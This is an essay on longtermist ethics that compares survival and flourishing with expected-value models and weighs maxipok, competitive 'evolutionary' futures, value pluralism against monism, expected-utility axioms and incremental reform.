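Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) provides a simple way to compare safety with what it costs. As in *No Easy Eutopia*, extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. The expected value of the future is then roughly

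EV = S × F

S (surviving) is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, and F (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if it does. A full calculation would add the expected value of the future after a catastrophe, but this makes almost no difference because a catastrophe is defined in the model as an event that almost guarantees a future with a value within 0.001 of zero. Another assumption is that today's choices don't affect the chance of surviving later centuries.

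Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 0.80 and F is 0.30, which gives an expected value of 0.24. A government then proposes permanent surveillance, compulsory colonies and an end to most research, which would raise S to 0.99 but reduce F to 0.10. Humanity would be much safer, but expected value would fall to about 0.10, less than half of what it was.

The plan would break even if F fell only to 0.24, since 0.99 × 0.24 is about 0.24. A society could therefore give up almost a fifth of its flourishing for this much extra safety. It could give up far more if it were in greater danger to begin with:

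| Chance of survival without the plan | Expected value without the plan | Expected value with the plan | Break-even level of flourishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The same harsh plan more than triples expected value if the chance of survival without it is only 10%, and it is worthwhile whenever that chance is below about a third. Supporters and opponents of extreme measures may therefore have the same values and disagree only about how dangerous the world is. The comparison assumes that the government has no gentler plan that is nearly as safe.

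The model assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, with an F of, say, −0.10, raising S from 0.80 to 0.99 would make matters worse.

As an illustration, Forethought puts survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%. Raising survival to 100% would increase expected value only from 0.08 to 0.10, while raising flourishing to 100% would increase it to 0.80. Each extra percentage point of flourishing would add eight times as much expected value as one of survival. The low figure for flourishing comes largely from the argument that the value of a future is a product of many factors, so anyone who doubts that argument has reason to give flourishing less of an advantage.

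A larger problem isn't always a better one to work on. Forethought acknowledges that if its case for flourishing is wrong, that is probably because flourishing is hard to improve. Most people want to live. The US government values a life at about $10 million when it assesses safety measures, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying. A single company or charity can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers, but better rules for dividing up space may need an international agreement, and some of those who have to agree may lose by it.

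On the other hand, efforts to prevent extinction may be most likely to make the difference in worlds with poor prospects. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The expected value of the future they have saved is therefore 1.9%, compared with the 10% they would have predicted beforehand.

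This doesn't settle the matter in favour of flourishing for people who expect extinction. If humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving, its survival would probably depend on something unusual, such as a war that destroys the most dangerous laboratories. It would be hard to know today which laws or institutions would help people after such a war, or whether those institutions would still exist.

### The case against maxipok

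Maxipok already rules out policies that secure survival at the expense of most of humanity's potential, since it treats a drastic loss of potential as a catastrophe. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that people can also do great good or harm without causing or preventing a catastrophe. Their longer essay for Forethought imagines that terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. In this scenario, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian and less varied society, making every later period 5% less valuable.

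Somebody who followed maxipok strictly would create the world government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic. But if the future without it would have a value of 1, expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula:

change in EV = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

P is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and K is the value of the future if people avoid one. P′ and K′ are the same quantities under the new policy. In this case, greater safety adds 0.01 and the less valuable future subtracts 0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. In the earlier example of surveillance and compulsory colonies, greater safety adds 0.057 and lower flourishing subtracts 0.198.

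Maxipok would still work if K hardly ever changed. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of this claim Dichotomy. If Dichotomy is true, nothing people do can produce a future that is only 5% worse, so they should concentrate on avoiding the very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

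**Once a society is reasonably good, it may keep improving until it is nearly perfect.** One reason is that people may want only so much comfort for themselves and, once they are rich enough, spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. In its essay, Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Some people might always want more for themselves, for example because they want to collect galaxies. A rich civilisation could also act on sincere but mistaken moral beliefs and spend its wealth on endless temples.

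Value may have a low ceiling, in which case most surviving civilisations might come close to it. The essay doubts that there is a matching limit on how bad things can get, so futures could still range from excellent to horrific. The idea of a low ceiling also has the problems that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss.

**One use of resources may be vastly better than all the others.** Any future that didn't use resources this way would then be almost worthless compared with one that did. The essay tests this with a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral feeling. Ten years is about 1,217 times as long as three days, so the three days would be worth more only if the best possible experience were more than about 1,217 times as good as those moments. Most people would probably choose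 the ten years. But people didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible, so their choices may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel, and the essay leaves the question open.

Even if one use of resources is far better than the rest, different groups could divide up the stars and only some of them might choose it. The future could then have almost any value between zero and the maximum. One reply is that the results would average out across a very large number of groups. Suppose each group has an even chance of using its stars well. With two groups, the share of stars used well could be none, half or all. With 10,000 groups of equal size, it would almost certainly be between 48% and 52%, so nearly all surviving futures would be about equally good. This supports maxipok only if nobody can change the odds. Raising each group's chance from 50% to 55% would make the average future 10%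 better without preventing any catastrophe.

A defender of maxipok can also weaken Dichotomy, the claim about two groups of futures. Perhaps most of the permanent changes people could predictably cause, such as a global tyranny, would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Preventing those changes would then already count as preventing existential catastrophes. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it has difficulty accounting for the authoritarian world government, which locks in a loss of only 5%.

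The best defence of maxipok is that it was only ever a rule of thumb. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that it was not a principle of absolute validity. Cases where it gives the wrong answer don't show that another rule would work better. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last for ever. Forethought's essay suggests that people should instead work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That advice covers more of what matters, but a government would struggle to tell which decisions qualified and could easily persuade itself that promoting its own ideology did.

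### When competition chooses survival

A civilisation could also come to put survival first without anyone deciding that it should. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

The spread of farming is his main historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or become farmers themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen this change. No ruler imposed it on the world, and nobody at the time could have stopped it everywhere.

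In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom describes two ways in which minds that run on computers could lose art, humour and play, or even consciousness. In the first, people can copy their minds, and the copies that do nothing but work earn more and make more copies. Art, humour and play may have evolved partly because they show others that a person is healthy and clever. If a simple test could measure ability directly, minds that spent time on jokes would earn less and make fewer copies. In the second, minds gradually replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard software, until the economy is enormously productive but nobody in it is conscious.

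Competition of this kind favours whatever copies itself and holds on to resources, rather than the survival of humanity as a whole. It can even threaten that survival, much as fishing boats can compete until no fish are left. Like the survival civilisation, its winners could still have given up everything that didn't help them survive.

Competition can produce good things, since people and everything they enjoy are products of evolution. But Assadi points out that being good at spreading is different from being good, and it would be surprising if the two always went together. If what spread best had too little value, the result could be an existential catastrophe that the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls value erosion. Someone who followed maxipok would try to prevent it, while someone who wanted only survival might see nothing wrong.

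### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could let people resist competitive pressure.

A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but make life worse. It would have to last, because a government that broke up after a million years would have controlled only a small fraction of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable. A world government could also become a tyranny that is very hard to remove. Assadi quotes Caplan's point that "Avoid all change" is easier for a regime to apply than a ban on only the changes that threaten its power.

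**Strong coordination** could do the same job without a single ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day and enforced the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But rivals have to trust each other's promises, and technology can help people break promises as well as keep them. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but could secretly pass fake warheads as real ones. The winning program did this by changing how much of the data it checked.

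**A strong advantage for defenders** could let each group ignore its rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distances between stars might protect future societies similarly. A group might then compete hard for territory and live as it pleased once it was safe, provided centuries of competition hadn't changed what it wanted.

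If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where the second probability assumes that there is no world government, and the third assumes that there is neither a world government nor strong coordination. With invented probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. If there is also a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first, it falls to about 17%. To get the minimum below 1%, somebody could be 80% confident at each step that the safeguard will exist if the earlier ones don't, which gives 0.8%.

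The formula depends heavily on its first assumption. Many practices survive today even though they seem competitively disadvantageous. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Assadi replies that the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate inefficient customs. If growth and invention eventually stop, a growing population could use up the surplus, and there would be enough time for competition to eliminate these customs.

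He also doubts that anybody can do much about it. The danger is greatest if competition shapes history more than decisions do, and in that case a decision to prevent it is less likely to work.

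## Whether there is one value or many

The civilisations devoted to research, order and survival all gave up things that most people care about. Perhaps there are many basic values, so any single aim leaves some of them out. Or perhaps these three are the wrong aims, and a civilisation that maximised the right one would lose nothing of value. Someone who holds the second view could consistently support building the whole future around a single value, such as happiness.

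Many great philosophers thought there was only one basic value. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* counts Hegel, Bentham, Mill and Moore among them, and says that pluralism has become the dominant view only fairly recently. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reports that most of her colleagues in philosophy find monism implausible. But she adds that the debate probably depends on how to tell one value from another, and that philosophers have made little progress on that question.

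### Berlin's case against a final harmony

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, gave the best-known argument for pluralism. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he blames the killing of people in the name of great ideals above all on the belief in a "final solution", a state of society in which everything good fits together.

In "The Pursuit of the Ideal", a lecture that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, Isaiah Berlin explained how he came to reject the idea that all true values are compatible. As a student, he noticed that most great thinkers assumed that every real question has one true answer, that people can find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Machiavelli made him doubt the last assumption. Machiavelli thought that a republic like ancient Rome needs proud, forceful citizens, and that people who practise Christian humility will get trampled. He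 believed nobody could have both sets of virtues, though he did not say that humility was bad.

Berlin gives many other examples of values that conflict. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak without a decent life. Spontaneity conflicts with careful planning. The Great Ideas (2022) reprints a passage in which he points out that learning you have an incurable disease makes you neither happier nor freer, so even knowledge can conflict with other values.

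More resources would not remove all of these conflicts. A judge can't give the same criminal both a full sentence and a pardon, however rich the country is. Berlin concludes that some "among the Great Goods cannot live together", and that a world containing all of them in full makes no sense even as an idea. He argues that anyone who promises a perfect future in which justice and mercy no longer conflict must mean something else by those words.

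He then argues that believing in a final harmony is dangerous, because almost any sacrifice seems worth making for a perfect society that would last for ever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a society would contain ten billion people for a million years, and that killing a million people today would raise the chance of reaching it by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is ten trillion years of perfect life. If each victim would have lived for another 40 years, the loss is 40 million years, so the gain is 250,000 times as large.

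This is a good description of how some revolutionaries have reasoned, but the calculation doesn't require harmony or a single value. A pluralist who added up knowledge, friendship and beauty over a million years could get the same result. The reasoning depends on a huge payoff, confidence in the 0.1 figure and no limit on the means. Berlin objects to the last two, saying that revolutions seldom have the results people expect, and that a decent society has some barriers nobody may cross, such as the ban on punishing people without trial. A monist could agree with him that the forecasts are unreliable and, for practical purposes, about the barriers.

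Good things can conflict even if there is only one kind of value. A hedonist with one free evening can't go to two concerts, although both would provide the same thing, pleasure. Chang notes that when Berlin called values incommensurable, he meant that people can't fully achieve them together. That alone doesn't show that there are several kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* mentions "many ambiguities and even obscurities" in his account of pluralism, and the gap between conflict and plurality is one of them.

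Berlin also overstates the political danger. In "A Message to the 21st Century", quoted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2014), he says that the search for a single ideal "invariably leads to coercion". But Bentham believed that only pleasure and pain mattered, and many of his followers campaigned for better prisons and a wider vote.

He says that if a society agreed on one goal, its only remaining problems would be about means, and technicians could solve those. This point is harder to answer, and it is true of all three imagined civilisations. For example, the official who checks the research records can ask whether a new laboratory will produce more findings, but the job never involves asking what findings are for.

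### Promises, children and regret

W. D. Ross, who compared two universes to show that knowledge is good in itself, also thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for wrongs they have done, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that, for Ross, these duties have nothing in common that would reduce them to one.

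Ross asks us to imagine that keeping a promise to one person would do 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units for somebody else. He thinks it far from obvious that you should break the promise. He means the totals to include indirect effects such as lost trust, so a utilitarian can't cite those effects as a further reason to keep it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a related point about parents, who try to give each child what it is due. They don't love an "aggregate child collective" and look for the best way to increase it. If they did, they might sacrifice one child to benefit another. If Ross and Anderson are right, a civilisation could weigh every good correctly, produce as much as possible and still act wrongly. Its mistake would be to maximise at all, so adding more values to the target would not correct it.

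Another argument for pluralism is based on regret. If you take £20 instead of £10, you have no reason to miss the £10. But in Chang's example, you accept a thrilling job in a city far from your friends. You may be right to go and still be sorry about the friendships, because the job doesn't replace them. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argue that this regret is rational, and that it would make no sense if the job and the friendships were different amounts of the same value.

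Thomas Hurka replies that people can feel regret even when only one value is at stake. If you can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another, you choose the ten, but you are sorry that the second person gets nothing. Monists can say the same about the job and the friendships, which they see as different sources of one value. The encyclopedia entry objects that a monist who counts only the total has to treat this regret as sympathy, not as recognition that something of moral importance has been lost. It describes the result as an impasse.

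Regret therefore seems to be fairly weak evidence about whether friends and pleasures matter for one reason or for many. It shows that people care about particular friends and pleasures, which neither side denies.

### What one ultimate value can support

Monists also deny that having one ultimate value means pursuing it all the time. John Stuart Mill thought happiness was the final test of every action, yet he defended free speech and people's right to live as they like, provided they don't harm others. He argued that people usually know their own circumstances best, and that society learns which ways of living work by letting people try them.

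Henry Sidgwick developed this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He pointed out that people who think constantly about their own pleasure tend to get less of it. He also thought that ordinary moral rules mostly promote happiness, so people should usually follow them without calculating. But rules conflict, for example when keeping a promise would be unkind, and Sidgwick thought we then need a more basic principle to decide between them.

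Philosophers now distinguish between a criterion, which determines whether an action is right, and a decision procedure, which people should use to choose what to do. A government could accept happiness as its criterion and still use a constitution with courts, elections and many separate rights as its decision procedure.

A monist can have a reason to balance different goods. Suppose research, freedom and welfare all make people happy, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. If total happiness in the 100-unit society is √r + √f + √w, someone who wanted only happiness would divide the resources equally. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the same effect with doughnuts. People enjoy each one less than the last, so a person who wants as much pleasure as possible will also listen to some music.

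These replies work well for societies like ours but are less reassuring over a million years, because both the rules and the balance depend on what happens to make people happy. A society that could build happiness machines would no longer need most of the rules or the balance. Sidgwick also accepted that it might sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend in public, and a ruler who agreed with him could publicly uphold the constitution while secretly ignoring it.

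Monists also argue that a list of values seems to need an explanation of why some things are on it and others aren't. A monist can say, for example, that everything on the list contributes to happiness, while a pluralist may have to say that the things on it just are valuable. Patricia Marino answers that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if it is false. She is right, but when nobody knows which view is true, simplicity still counts in monism's favour.

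Monists have difficulty naming a value that is really one thing. "Wellbeing" may be a label for pleasure, health, achievement and so on, in which case someone who says that only wellbeing matters is effectively a pluralist. Defenders of order face the same problem when they say that real order includes justice and contentment. These additions make order more appealing but less of a single principle.

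### Does choosing need a common measure?

A government with enough money for a hospital or a concert hall, but not both, has to choose. It is natural to think that the government needs a common measure to compare them, and that this measure is what really matters.

Williams called the assumption behind this "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". People weigh beauty against cost without thinking that beauty is a kind of saving. Chang explains why this is possible by separating two ideas that are easy to confuse:

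- Two values are **incommensurable** if there is no common unit for measuring them both, so that we can't say one thing is 20 units better than another.
- Two options are **incomparable** if we can't rank them at all, even roughly.

Values can lack a common unit and still allow a ranking, as when somebody lists their priorities without putting numbers on them. Chang also thinks that we always compare things in some respect, such as beauty or a good life, and that the ranking can change with the situation. Saving a life normally matters far more than a good meal, but a doctor who could save more people by working 20 hours a day instead of 16 doesn't make a mistake if she sometimes goes out to dinner.

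Pluralists still need to explain how people reach these judgements. Many appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for a good person's ability to see what a situation calls for. This may describe how experienced people decide, but it gives outsiders no way to check their decisions, which matters a lot when a government is making the judgements. A rough common measure may therefore be worth having even if it is partly artificial. Aristotle denied that money measures every value, but hinted that a currency was good enough for practical purposes.

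### Why one function is not one good

A famous theorem seems to give monists more help. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anybody whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they were maximising a single quantity. The preferences are between gambles, and the conditions, or axioms, are these:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
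- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If you prefer A to B, you also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other percentages.

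If your preferences satisfy all four, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that you always prefer the gamble with the higher average utility. One way to do this is to give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. An outcome then has a utility of 0.3 if you are indifferent between it and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. Moorhouse and MacAskill used this method to measure futures, comparing them with gambles between extinction and a best feasible future.

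A consistent person can pursue more than one good. The numbers describe the person's preferences, which can be about anything. The table shows three people choosing how to divide the 100 units.

| What the person cares about | Utility | Best split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research only | r | (100, 0, 0) |
| Happiness, which comes from all three | √r + √f + √w | Equal shares |
| Three separate goods, all of them essential | Cube root of r × f × w | Equal shares |

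The second person is a monist and the third is a pluralist, but they choose the same split and each maximises one function. Maximising a single function therefore need not produce the losses in the research civilisation, which came from a function that left things out or weighted them badly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, true utility is a single function, and the harm comes from replacing it with one that covers fewer goods. Critics of maximising science, order or survival therefore need to argue for pluralism only against a monist who has picked the right value.

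The theorem doesn't show that people ought to satisfy the axioms, though. One of them, continuity, rules out absolute limits. Suppose somebody thinks that no gain in comfort could justify even the tiniest chance of experimenting on an unwilling person. They prefer a comfortable society without such experiments to a slightly less comfortable one without them, and prefer both to a society with the experiments. Continuity requires them to accept some small enough chance of the experiments in exchange for the extra comfort. They reject every such chance, and their preferences are clear, though they may be unwise.

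Completeness is even more open to doubt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves weren't sure that people can always say which of two things they prefer, and the economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom.

### A lawyer, a clarinettist and a small pay rise

The usual argument against completeness uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Somebody can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, goes like this:

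1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.

If the two original careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. The pay rise is an improvement, but it doesn't make law the better choice, so the careers were not equally good. Neither was better than the other, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between them.

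Chang named this the small-improvement argument. It applies to civilisations as well as careers. If one civilisation understood the universe deeply and another had wonderful art and close friendships, many people would say that neither was better. They would still say so if the first civilisation proved one more theorem.

Some philosophers reject the conclusion. One reply is that one of the careers is better, or the two are equal, but we don't know enough to tell. This can't be ruled out, since people who have been neither lawyers nor clarinettists may be wrong about both. Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Just as there may be no definite fact about whether a man with thin hair is bald, it may be neither true nor false that law is a better career than music. The vagueness affects only borderline cases, since a man with no hair is clearly bald and a good career is clearly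 better than a miserable one. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle that other philosophers have attacked with many counterexamples.

Chang (2002) accepts the argument but doesn't think it makes the careers incomparable. In *The possibility of parity*, she proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. If we improve the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd if one tiny step made comparison impossible. Critics dispute that last claim because many small steps can add up to a large change.

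When some goods can't be ranked against each other, a series of trades that each look acceptable can also leave people worse off. Suppose a civilisation has deep understanding and one extra theorem, and trades both for art and friendship, which are no worse. Later it trades the art and friendship for deep understanding without the theorem, which is also no worse. It now has less than it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse than that.

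### What a pluralist can still condemn

If knowledge and freedom are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be ranked against each other, a critic of single-principle futures may be unable to say that the research civilisation is worse than a balanced one.

One solution is to use several utility functions and call one option better than another only if all of them rank it higher. The table applies this method to the 100-unit society, using two invented functions. The first gives more weight to research (r^0.5 × f^0.25 × w^0.25), and the second to freedom (r^0.25 × f^0.5 × w^0.25).

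| Split (research, freedom, welfare) | More weight on research | More weight on freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (50, 25, 25) | 35.4 | 29.7 |
| (51, 25, 25), with one extra unit | 35.7 | 29.9 |
| (25, 50, 25) | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The functions rank the first and third splits differently, and adding one more unit of research doesn't change that, just as the pay rise didn't settle the choice of career. But each function ranks (100, 0, 0) last of the four. A pluralist can therefore be unsure how to balance research and freedom and still be sure that a society shouldn't give up freedom completely.

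This depends on multiplying the goods together. If they were added instead, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the research-leaning function would give (100, 0, 0) a score of 50 and (50, 25, 25) a score of 37.5, while the freedom-leaning function would give them 25 and 31.25. Because the functions would disagree, the pluralist could not call the research society worse. A pluralist therefore also needs some view about how far one value can make up for another.

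### From many values to a free society

Berlin thought pluralism supported a measure of personal freedom. If good things conflict and no formula settles the conflict, people have to choose between them, so the freedom to choose is important.

John Gray, a political philosopher who wrote a book about Berlin, argues that this doesn't follow, because if liberty is one value among many, a society may reasonably rank tradition or social peace above it. A world with monastic, traditional and liberal societies might realise more kinds of good than a world with only liberal societies. Gray proposes instead that people with different ways of life agree on terms for living together in peace.

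George Crowder and William Galston defend the connection between value pluralism and liberalism. Crowder argues that people need to think for themselves when values conflict and no formula settles the choice, so a society should encourage personal autonomy. Galston argues that officials need a justification for forcing everyone to live one way, and can't provide one by claiming that their ranking of values is correct for everyone. He would let groups live by strict traditions as long as their members could leave.

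Gray can reply to Crowder that autonomy is just another value to weigh. Galston's argument works only if coercion needs a special justification, and pluralism doesn't show that it does. A ruler could also say that he forbids protests to prevent a riot, without claiming to have ranked any values permanently. Berlin himself later said he believed in both pluralism and liberalism but saw no logical connection between them, and Gray seems to be right on this point.

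Whether there is one value or many matters less when a society maximises a single principle than when it only gives that principle a high priority. Gray might accept a government that gives order a high priority. A government that maximised order everywhere would leave no room for other ways of life, and all three philosophers would have reasons to oppose it.

### Postponing the choice

Some recent writers apply these arguments to artificial intelligence. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed utility function can completely represent human values, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes and on Berlin's pluralist view no such ranking exists.

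Engineers often respond by giving a system several objectives. The system can then discard any option that does worse than another on one objective without doing better on any other. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones weighing the objectives, because the system must still pick one of the remaining options when it acts. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, but asking would be too slow for a system that makes many decisions.

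The 100-unit society shows why this is a serious problem. The first step rules out no split that uses all 100 units, not even (100, 0, 0), so it leaves nearly all the important decisions unmade. But Spizzirri concludes too quickly that values can't be ranked because they lack a common measure. Chang and Williams distinguish between these two claims. An arbitrary choice can also be harmless once the clearly bad options are gone; for example, tossing a coin between two good careers doesn't wrong the clarinettist.

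In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) suggest examining the options more closely before weighing anything. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. If they divide it, each seems to gain only what the other loses. Then they realise the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about.

Their main theorem concerns one person who splits an option into two more detailed versions. Suppose a policy seems to be worth 10. On closer inspection, it turns out to have one version worth 12 and another worth 8, though nobody knows beforehand which is which. The average is still 10, but the person can now choose the 12. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is always positive if three conditions hold:

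- The current value of the option equals what the person expects it to be, on average, after thinking more carefully.
- The person thinks the two versions might differ in value.
- Thinking costs nothing.

If thinking uses resources and each round helps less than the last, the best policy is to stop when the next round would use resources worth more than its expected gain. If successive rounds gain 2, 1 and 0.5, and each uses resources worth 0.6, one should stop after two rounds, with a net gain of 1.8.

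The same method can sometimes remove a conflict between values. Suppose policy A scores 8 for knowledge and 4 for freedom, while policy B scores 5 and 6. Looking more closely at A could reveal either of these pairs:

| | First version of A | Second version of A | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucky case | Knowledge 9, freedom 7 | Knowledge 7, freedom 1 | The first version beats B on both |
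| Unlucky case | Knowledge 9, freedom 5 | Knowledge 7, freedom 3 | The conflict with B remains |

London and Mohseni prove only that the lucky case has some chance of occurring if the person hasn't already ruled it out. They say their method avoids the question of weights rather than answering it. Berlin's judge could examine a sentence and a pardon closely and still not find an option that provides both in full.

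The theorem also assumes that people are making their existing commitments more precise. A society devoted to research could follow London and Mohseni's advice, which they summarise as "refine, then maximize". After enough reflection, it might decide that the digits of π don't count as knowledge, but it would still close the theatres in favour of research.

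## Ways to pursue the good without a single target

A society devoted to research could keep its theatres open by making it illegal to close them. Suppose the 100-unit society still wants as much research as possible, but its constitution reserves at least 20 units a year for freedom and 30 for welfare. It now chooses (50, 20, 30) instead of (100, 0, 0). Maximising an incomplete target still pushes the omitted goods down to their lower bounds, but the constitution has raised the bounds for freedom and welfare. Setting these minimums doesn't require working out how much research a unit of freedom is worth, so they suit people who think the two have no common measure.

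The society will still give freedom exactly 20 units, and officials will look for spending that counts as freedom but interferes least with research. They might hold elaborate elections for posts with no power. Goods that the founders forgot get no protection. The minimums can also conflict. If a disaster leaves only 40 units, the society can't meet both, and somebody has to decide which to break.

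Rights forbid certain acts rather than guaranteeing an amount of some good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished treating rights as limits on action from trying to minimise violations. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the police frame an innocent man. A government that minimises violations would frame him, while one that treats his right as a limit would refuse. Minimising violations is itself a single target, which a government could use to justify a great deal of surveillance.

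Limits are harder to defend as the stakes rise. Nozick left open whether a government may break them to prevent a moral catastrophe, and a ruler who wants to break them can usually claim that one is coming. Rights also conflict, as when a newspaper's freedom to report threatens a defendant's chance of a fair trial. Courts can settle such cases one by one, but judges then have a lot of influence over which goods survive.

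Some liberals rely mainly on exit rights, which allow people to leave a society. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview of what people might aim for once AGI exists, these rights would let communities with very different values coexist without agreeing on which are correct. People born under an order-maximising government could go elsewhere. But somebody has to make that government let them leave, and nobody can leave the jurisdiction of whoever does this. People who leave also need somewhere to go, and a journey between stars might take so long that the society they chose would have changed completely by the time they arrived.

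### Small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a government should fight the worst present evils, such as hunger or unemployment, one at a time instead of rebuilding society according to a plan. He called this piecemeal social engineering. He thought people agree more easily about what is intolerable than about what is ideal.

Small changes also make mistakes easier to trace. If a ministry reforms farms, schools and courts in the same year and the harvest fails, nobody can be sure which reform was responsible. Nyerere's officials moved at least five million Tanzanians within a few years. If they had first moved 100,000 and waited for two harvests, they could have discovered the dry soil before moving the rest.

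Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies a similar idea to new laws and institutions, which would expire unless people renewed them. They could expire after 20 years, or after computers had done a certain amount of work, in case machines sped up history a great deal. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary.

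Expiry dates would make a bad aim harder to entrench. If a law comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 99% chance of passing each time, it has an even chance of lapsing within about 1,400 years. But a law that protects free speech would be just as likely to lapse under the same rules. Later generations could restore that protection, unless somebody had used its absence to silence them.

Piecemeal reform works badly when a single mistake could leave nobody to correct it. A country can try out a school policy and reverse it, but it can't learn from an engineered disease that kills everyone. Defences against one of Bostrom's black balls would have to be ready in advance. Popper's method would let a government build such defences in stages and test each one, but it gives much less help in deciding whether to build them before anyone has seen the danger.

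A series of small steps can also lead to an outcome nobody would have agreed to at the start, since each new surveillance camera may seem reasonable given the cameras already there. Fighting the worst evils can become a single aim too. Popper suggested that governments should try to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who followed only this principle, and had a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly, would have a duty to use it. Popper also wanted democracy and personal freedom, so the objection applies to a ruler who adopts only part of his view.

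### Stopping at good enough

A society can also keep its aim but stop pursuing it once it has achieved enough. The economist Herbert Simon called it "satisficing" to choose an option that meets a set standard without looking for the best one. If the 100-unit society decides that 40 units of knowledge are enough, it can produce them with about 74 units of research and welfare spending, which leaves 26 for freedom. A maximiser would use all 100 to produce about 54 units of knowledge.

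Satisficing helps with the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the society has less reason to create extreme conditions. But the old split of (70, 0, 30) also meets the standard of at least 40 units of knowledge. The standard permits 26 units of freedom but doesn't require any.

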